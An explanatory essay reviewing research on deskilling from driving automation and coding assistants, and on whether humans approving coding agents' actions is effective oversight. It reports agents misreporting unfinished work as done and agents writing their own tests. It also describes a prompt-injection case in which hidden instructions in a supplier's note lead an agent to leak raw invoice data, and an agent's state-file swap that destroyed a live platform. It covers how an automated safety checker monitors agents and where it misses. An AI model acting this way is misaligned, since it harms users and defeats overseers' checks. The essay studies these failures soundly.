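Some Level 2 systems switch off their steering support whenever the driver turns the wheel. Others have cooperative steering, which stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, and General Motors' and Tesla's were not.

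The owners watched videos from the driver's seat and said what they would do. On a clear, empty road, both groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. When the car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer touched the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to choose staying hands-free than owners of the other kind, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

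Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. This is plausible, and it would mean that drivers are more willing to take over a small part of the task when doing so doesn't turn off the automation altogether. Being allowed to drive hands-free probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because each group included one brand that allowed it and one that did not.

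However, the survey recorded what people said they would do in a situation shown on video, and drivers may act differently in traffic or give the answer that sounds responsible. Nissan buyers may also be more or less cautious than Tesla buyers. Most owners believed their system was cooperative whether or not it was, so their answers were unreliable even about their own cars. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to the two kinds of steering and observe them on the road.

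### What crash records show

In its studies of insurance claims and police reports, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than inattention causes, though they might if they steer and brake well enough.

Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with similar crash-avoidance features also had fewer claims, and their Level 2 system again made no statistically significant difference. The claims data do not include the type of road or whether the driver had switched the Level 2 system on.

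In police reports from 17 states, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for those with only automatic braking and collision warnings. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and the differences were greatest in the dark. The cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the gap.

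These studies do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous either. Most drivers use it only occasionally, so even a considerable effect would be hard to detect. If a system prevented a fifth of crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for a tenth of their driving, total crashes would fall by only about 2%. An equal increase in risk would be just as hard to detect. The cars were 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the results, so newer systems could be better or worse.

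### Does driving skill itself decay?

There is little evidence that Level 2 driving erodes people's ability to drive, and most of it is self-reported. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone, and several described losing skills, mainly in parking. One said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera". A camera helps the driver see but does none of the driving, so this is weak evidence about Level 2.

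Some Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* felt uncomfortable or frightened when they had to drive manually. One had borrowed a friend's ordinary car for a road trip and felt unable to look away from the road. This driver had lost confidence but may well have been driving more carefully than before. Confidence and skill can change separately, as the airline pilots who overrated their own instrument flying showed.

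Drivers may carry habits of attention from assisted driving into manual driving. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long looks away from the road after they went back to steering themselves. This is dangerous, but it is a change in attention, not a loss of steering ability.

None of these studies tested how well experienced drivers steer, brake or spot hazards before and after months of Level 2 use. Steering seems unlikely to decline much, because the volunteers in the Volvo studies still drove manually for more than three fifths of their highway time, and pilots kept well-practised hand-eye skills fairly well. The ability to spot hazards early might fade sooner, since it depends on following the traffic, which distracted drivers stop doing. But this is a guess based on pilots' trouble with navigation.

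The best direct measurements of unassisted driving come from people learning something new. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, taught 60 people, mostly university students, either to drive a racing circuit or to parallel park in a simulator. Everyone first drove alone, then practised in one of three ways, then drove alone again. One group practised without help. A second had ordinary shared control, which blends the inputs of an expert driver or controller with the learner's:

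control = α × expert + (1 − α) × learner

With α at 0.8, the expert's input counted four times as much as the learner's. The third group used a method that steers learners towards situations they can learn from. It estimates how well people do from each position on the road with and without help, and uses the difference to measure how much there is to learn there. Very easy or hopeless positions score low because help changes little. The method then favours paths that combine a high learning score with good driving, and reduces help in the positions with the most to learn.

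On the racing circuit, learners using this method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those with ordinary shared control. In parking, they improved more than seven times as much, but mainly from a starting angle that nobody had practised. These ratios are large partly because the group with ordinary shared control improved so little. Learners who practised without assistance improved their lap times the most, but had more than twice as many collisions on the circuit as either assisted group.

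Each group had only ten people, and practice consisted of two laps or four parking attempts. The experiments show impaired skill formation, because the participants had no racing skill to lose, although Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce "skill atrophy". The result therefore applies more directly to someone learning to drive in a car that does most of the steering than to a driver with 20 years of practice.

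## How coding assistants affect what programmers learn

Even experienced programmers are often beginners at something, because the languages, libraries and tools they use keep changing. A coding assistant can therefore impair learning even in someone who has written code for ten years. In several randomized experiments, people who used AI for unfamiliar programming work knew less about it afterward than people who did more of the work themselves. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether programmers also lose skills they already had.

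### The Trio experiment

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI help.

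The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Both the summary and the paper give the difference as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points, since 50 is about a quarter less than 67. Even 17 points may be slightly too high, because the paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and a chart description in the summary lists the group without AI at about 65%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

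AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The averages probably understate the time saved, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The main study also supplied syntax hints, which made the tasks easier to do without AI. The researchers added the hints because, in a 20-person pilot, people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax and AI users were significantly faster.

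The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, which a programmer has to do when an agent's code fails, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learn to debug by running into errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median AI user ran into one. Many were typing slips, but fixing others required understanding Trio. For example, people who called an asynchronous function without waiting for its result had to work out how Trio runs such functions, which was also covered in the quiz. The researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

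The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, including among people who had been coding for seven years or more. Several AI users regretted how they had worked, and one wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." The set-up partly encouraged this, because the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of 150 dollars. A programmer who needs Trio for upcoming work has more reason to learn it than the participants did.

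### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and described six patterns of use, which cover 24 of the 26 people in the group.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: asked only for code and used it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance: asked a question or two, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
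| Iterative debugging: kept asking the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension: got the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid: asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The higher-scoring half took about 23 minutes on average and the lower-scoring half about 24. The people who kept sending their errors back to the AI were so slow that they raised the lower-scoring half's average.

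The most striking contrast is between people who delegated the work to the AI, who scored 39%, and people who had it generate code and then asked about it, who scored 86%. Both groups let the AI write the program, but the second group also asked a few questions and spent four or five more minutes. Retyping the AI's code doesn't seem to have made a difference, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

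However, the 86% comes from two people, and everyone chose their own way of working. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming would have known what to ask and would probably have scored well anyway. About 70% of the AI group had used asyncio, Python's standard library for such programs. These differences do not show that a delegator would have learned more by asking questions. Liu and colleagues' comparison of asking for hints with asking for answers has the same weakness.

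The results for the progressive reliance group are slightly more suggestive because its members changed their behaviour partway through, asking questions during the first task and delegating the second. They did badly on the quiz largely because they had mastered none of the second task's concepts. This compares the same people under both approaches, but there were only four of them, and the second task may have been harder.

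### Making people explain the code

Researchers have to assign the pattern of AI use themselves to find out whether changing it changes what people learn. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) assigned novices to work without AI, use it freely, or explain its code before continuing. The two AI groups' programs worked about equally well, scoring 92% with free use and 89% with explanations. When these groups then had to maintain their programs without AI, 77% of those who had used it freely failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code, according to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026).

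This is better evidence that asking for understanding makes a difference than the six patterns are. But the explanations took time, and that group averaged 65 minutes on the first task, compared with 48 for the free-use group, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer with the program.

Restricting AI help does not always improve learning. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), some students used an AI coach that gave a limited number of hints, while others used AI without restrictions. Over seven weeks, both groups improved by similar amounts on a test of concepts, though the students with the coach became more confident. Some of them complained about the limit, and a few who got stuck looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

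Limiting hints and requiring explanations may have led to different results because a student who runs out of hints can wait, guess or look at a neighbour's screen, while one who must explain a piece of code has to think about it at least briefly. The two studies also differed in length, students and tests, which may also explain the difference.

Teaching people to ask better questions is another option. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course to different kinds of instruction, from a short reminder to an exercise with automated feedback, and found that brief instruction improved how they prompted AI for learning. Better prompts may lead to more learning, but the evidence for this in *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) is only correlational. Students who received more explanations from the AI learned more, and those who put more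 of the assignment into their prompts learned less.

### Later tests and coding agents

Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after they had lost the assistant. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that a drop in performance in such experiments may partly reflect motivation or the need to adjust. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short C programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, then tested them immediately and again after 48 hours.

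The ChatGPT group scored 89% on its code and the search group 69%. On questions about the tasks, answered without access to the code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, while the search group scored 53% and 52%. The gap stayed almost the same, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with but did not forget faster. Some of the questions concerned details of the submitted programs, which people remember less well if they didn't write the code themselves. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI had no significant effect on retention, immediately or a week later.

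A chat assistant also leaves more work to the programmer than an agent does, because the user has to formulate questions and put the answers into the program, whereas an agent edits the files itself. Shen and Tamkin therefore expected agents to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students who had to program a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

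The agent users finished sooner and wrote better programs, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked (d above 0.80). Shen and Tamkin measured general knowledge of a library, whereas these questions tested something closer to Bainbridge's running picture. Even an expert who uses an agent can lack that picture, because the expert did not write the code.

In a final task, everyone had to add features using only the chatbot for help. The former agent users understood less but did about as well as the others, or slightly better, because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the former agent users did worse. The adjusted result is hard to interpret because students who had written good code mostly by themselves were probably stronger programmers, and the only control for this was a 12-question quiz. Clean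 code from an agent may make up for some of what its user doesn't know, at least in a small program where the next step is clear.

Many of the agent users knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its edits, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The chess players also kept pressing the button even though they were aware of the harm.

### Experienced programmers over months

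These experiments lasted a few weeks at most and measured what people learned about something new, so they do not show deskilling. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, let them work with agents for months and test them again. Nobody appears to have published such a study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the evidence on deskilling across fields, finds only the contested Polish colonoscopy study, the precedent of aviation, and some small or correlational results.

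Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of these, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and their work shifted somewhat towards checking. If those reports are accurate, the engineers practised writing code less, which is the first step towards losing the skill. But the paper reports no test of what they could do without AI, and it omits their answers to the survey's questions about skills. The surveys also predate most of the shift to agents that write nearly all of a program.

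The largest set of records comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where people practise on programming puzzles and compete for a rating. Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from three signs: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

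Most users had no recorded link to the two big international contests that ban AI and supervise participants in person. Among these users, those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved more slowly. A pattern one standard deviation stronger corresponded to a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those contests, there was no clear relationship. At the contest for university teams, recent entrants who had moved further towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on better-scoring teams, but this result is based on 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

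In Yao's explanation, people who have to perform without AI use it to practise better, while many others let it replace their practice. That would fit the six patterns in the Trio experiment. But the three signs may not measure AI use very well. Recent entrants differed most from earlier users at the same career stage on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to give a correct first answer, and hardly at all on the easiest ones. Users who joined shortly before the first AI coding tools appeared also looked much like recent entrants at the same stage. Contests on Codeforces are unsupervised too, so AI may have raised some people's ratings. What Yao calls erosion is slower growth in skill, so even if AI caused it, it would be impaired skill formation rather than a loss of existing skill.

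The missing study is becoming harder to carry out. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that more and more developers were declining to join its experiment on AI and productivity because they did not want to work without AI. A test of unaided skill would have the same problem, and the people who declined would probably be the ones who rely on AI most. Participants who do join may also use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

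In other occupations, months of AI use have not always left people worse at working without it. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Yao also cites a study of call centre workers who had been using an AI assistant. They still handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it, though some of that improvement may have come from experience.

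### Why some help teaches

The clearest evidence that AI can improve unaided skill comes from writing. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues gave 2,238 people a short lesson on clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised the text according to the lesson's principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

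People who had practised with AI put in less effort, typing about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters afterwards (d = 0.38). The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, people who had practised with AI also did better than people who had received feedback from professional editors. GPT-4o scored the letters on how well they followed the same principles the tool applied, so people may have scored higher for imitating the tool. The benefit was smaller when human judges compared pairs of letters. They picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and the letters of people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

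In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who used the tool. This suggests that the tool helped by showing people a good example, since much of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page. Lira and colleagues doubt that this carries over to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't reveal how to find it. A working Trio program, for example, does not show which errors its author avoided, or why.

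Practising alone also taught the writers less than it taught the programmers. A day later, people who had practised writing alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all, so AI users lost little by practising less. The programmers without AI got much better feedback, because each time they ran their code they could see whether it worked and often what had gone wrong. Programmers therefore lose more learning when they hand that work to an assistant.

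The effect of AI tutoring on mathematics learning can depend on how the tutor helps. Hamsa Bastani, one of the chess experiment's researchers, and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to *When AI performs, what remains?*, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised students' practice grades by 48%, but after they lost access, their exam grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. Yao reports that a second version of the tutor, which gave hints, also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

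The hints did less harm, probably because they left the students to do the steps that the exam would require. Chess computers can help players for the same reason. A computer opponent makes a player find moves, whereas the button in the chess experiment revealed them. Yao cites research in which training against a computer opponent raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. But the seven-week study of the programming coach is a reason not to assume that hints are enough. They help only if the student does the remaining work, and they may add little if students with full access to AI would have done that work anyway.

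### Which expertise an agent's user still needs

A programmer who works with agents may not need every skill earlier programmers needed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. So users still practise planning but get little practice in carrying out the details.

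Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at their particular task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice when it breaks one, while an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

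Users with more of this kind of expertise had better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

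Expertise made a bigger relative difference in sessions that ran into trouble. Experts reached verified success in 15% of these sessions and novices in 4%. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures are the most relevant to oversight because a user may have to take over when a session runs into trouble, at least by redirecting the agent.

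The ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. If the agent misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the user may look less expert than they are. The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the work, but not for this bias.

Programming knowledge still matters, despite the small gap between occupations. Among the agent users in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, knowledge of web programming strongly predicted how well students understood the code. It made no difference to how well the first version of the game worked, since almost everyone's worked well. The finished games therefore didn't show which students would be able to find a fault.

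Users also need a way to become experts. Many of today's experts learned their subjects before agents existed, just as the operators Bainbridge described had learned through manual control before automation. The Trio experiment suggests that a programmer who delegates all the work when first using a library may remain a novice at it. Novices were the users who most often gave up when the agent ran into trouble.

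## Whether approving an agent's actions is effective oversight

A programmer's expertise helps only if the programmer applies it before an agent does damage. Many coding agents provide that chance by asking for approval before they act. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and the user allows or refuses each one. In a large test in August 2026, people let most dangerous commands through, while an automated checker blocked most of them. Automated checkers may therefore be better than people at judging single commands, but an overseer also has to judge what the agent is trying to do and whether its plan makes sense.

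### What a prompt requires of the user

To answer an approval prompt well, a user has to know what the command does, why the agent wants to run it and what damage it could cause. Most prompts offer little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a preview of file changes or a written plan. Even a short command can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

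An action may also be dangerous because of something the agent did much earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. Grigorev faced a similar problem. The command he approved destroyed the live platform only because the agent had swapped in the old state file.

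Users also have to make these judgements many times an hour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that reading and approving requests "really is exhausting", and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions about approval prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since few people like to admit to carelessness.

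Developers who review an agent's code carefully are only slightly more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who had not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

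### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had refused. Adding a tester to the checker would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have got past both.

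People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, which could explain part of the drop.

A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test, so the false alarm rate matters too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version worked in March 2026. A second AI model read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence its decision. A quick first pass leaned towards blocking, and the model reasoned through only the actions that this pass flagged. On 10,000 real actions from sessions at Anthropic,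 the full process blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic published this test, like its figures on auto-approval, to support the change of default, so it had an interest in the result. It had also committed to the conclusion before the data appeared. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying then that the main risks were far lower than with "the average human reviewer".

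The setting probably made people look worse at oversight than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had little reason to study each prompt. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. I would expect people protecting their own work to refuse more often, but the checker caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and I doubt the setting explains all of that difference.

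Other studies have found that people perform much better under different conditions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 24%, but took about twice as long to decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

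In both studies, participants had no job other than reviewing requests, the sessions were short and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to do and faced one bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to everyday use. People can evidently do better than 13.6%, but the conditions of everyday use make it harder to judge requests well.

Records from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic's safety system flagged some sessions in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

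### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their argument has four steps, and the quality of the evidence varies from step to step.

| Step | Most relevant evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prompts and output wear down attention | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Direct, but only within a session |
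| Delegating work weakens the skills needed to judge it | People learning new programming tools learned less with AI, especially about debugging | Indirect for experienced programmers |
| People with weaker skills catch fewer errors | Experts rescued troubled Claude Code sessions more often than novices | Correlational |
| Careless approvals train future agents to seek easy approval | None for coding agents | Hypothesis |

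The first step is about attention, which may recover by the next morning, and the second is about skill. Anthropic did not test the same people again after a break, so it did not measure lasting damage. For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether someone can still find a fault in a program.

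Delegating work to an agent weakens overseers because it deprives them of practice at writing and debugging code. They would get just as little practice if they turned off every approval prompt and let the agent work alone. Constant approval is a separate problem because it tires them.

The fourth step concerns how companies train agents. If a company uses people's approvals as a sign of good work, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, skimmable summaries. This would make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and do not show that it has happened.

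### How experienced developers cut corners

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it while it worked. They took four kinds of shortcut when reviewing.

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. This fails when the agent departs from the plan.
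- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The tests may not cover the fault, and sometimes the agent wrote them.
- They skimmed. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each new function before publishing the code and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. This works only for someone who knows what the program should contain.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One said of an unfamiliar library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

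Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The first three save an expert effort, and the expert can still look more closely when something seems off. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is different, because the developer lacks the expertise to do that. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but careful review is a weak check if the reviewer cannot tell good code from bad.

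The interviews did not measure how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews to support their argument, but Samir Passi worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

### If machines check better, is the skill still needed?

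Perhaps people no longer need the skill that Mitchell and colleagues want to protect. The checker caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, its performance did not decline, and it missed almost nothing that they caught. Keeping every user good at reading shell commands would take time away from their own work. Prompts can also backfire, because people who tire of them turn on modes with no checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 problem reports involved users who had let the agent act without prompts. Losing a skill also does no harm while the machine works. It did not hurt the Finnish accountants until their firm replaced the software.

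Mitchell and colleagues reply to a related claim, that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They say that this depends on abilities AI has not yet shown, that laws and safety frameworks still require oversight, and that some failures are unavoidable because agents serve people with different needs. The August test makes the first point largely out of date for dangerous commands. The second point shows only that someone must oversee the AI, not that they can do it well. The third is stronger because a checker cannot always work out what a particular person wants.

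Whether people still need to oversee agents therefore depends on the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone stops or corrects a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, someone follows a system's performance over many cases and redesigns or retrains it if necessary, as when a designer notices that the AI has become less accurate. Catching dangerous commands is real-time work that a machine can do well, because there are many commands to check and the danger is often visible in the command itself. Four other oversight tasks are harder to hand over to a machine.

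In March, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The checker has to infer intentions that the user already knows. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history.

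People are not reliable judges of whether an action goes beyond the instructions either. In one version of Yan's study, an AI model flagged all seven actions that did, and people still approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, such as those for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but 37 of 44 people allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate was still 40%, and people approved many requests to read private messages or bank transactions. But they also corrected the model's false alarms. It had flagged three actions that the task required, and people let nearly all of the required work go ahead.

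**Judging plans.** Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, possibly because plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, so users can compare them with what they had in mind. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also stepped in mostly to correct the agent's direction: 65% did so because it had misunderstood the task and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, compared with 34% because of a risky command. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

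The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them. Someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind, or accept a bad one that reads well. Anthropic planted bad commands but no bad plans, so there is no comparable figure for how many bad plans users would catch.

**Handling unusual cases.** Yan had an AI model sort 20 software tools by what they could do, ten times each. It labeled the ten clear tools the same way every time, but its labels for five of the ten difficult ones varied between runs. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then takes over when both the agent and the checker are stuck, probably after approving very little by hand, which is the position Bainbridge described.

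Someone has to decide which actions the checker should block and find out what it lets through. Nothing would have flagged the 110 commands that got past both the checker and the testers in ordinary use. Finding such misses takes someone who can read commands and recognise the dangerous ones. Specialists could do this for everyone, so the objection is partly right. Most users could safely lose this skill as long as enough other people kept it.

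Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and in March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. Grigorev's deletion command was this kind of change. But users who leave every ordinary command to the checker get no practice for reviewing the high-stakes ones.

### How better agents move the boundary

Machines are already taking over part of the work of judging goals. The model in Yan's study recognised every action that went beyond the instructions, although the scripted tasks made this easier than in a long programming session. The checker's miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August come from different sets of commands, so they do not show how fast it is improving.

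Agents can also work for longer without help. Anthropic says its newer models can run for hours on large tasks, and that auto mode makes this more practical because the agent does not have to wait for approvals. Each decision about a goal or plan then covers more work, so a misunderstanding at the start does more damage.

For now, users have much to check in agents' work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. Most said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

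If agents become better planners than their users, people will have good reason to delegate planning too, and to stop practising it. They will still have to say what they want and decide whether to trust the checker. That decision will become harder as the checker fails less often, because people will see too few failures to learn to recognise them.

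## How to design the autonomy setting

As agents fail less often, their users get less unplanned practice at taking over, so designers have to decide how much checking and practice to build into the autonomy setting. The setting has five parts, each of which can help against a different failure.

| Part of the setting | Main options | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Levels offered | All or nothing, or steps in between | Tired users turning off every check |
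| Default | Cautious, or whatever has worked best in tests | Users never choosing a level at all |
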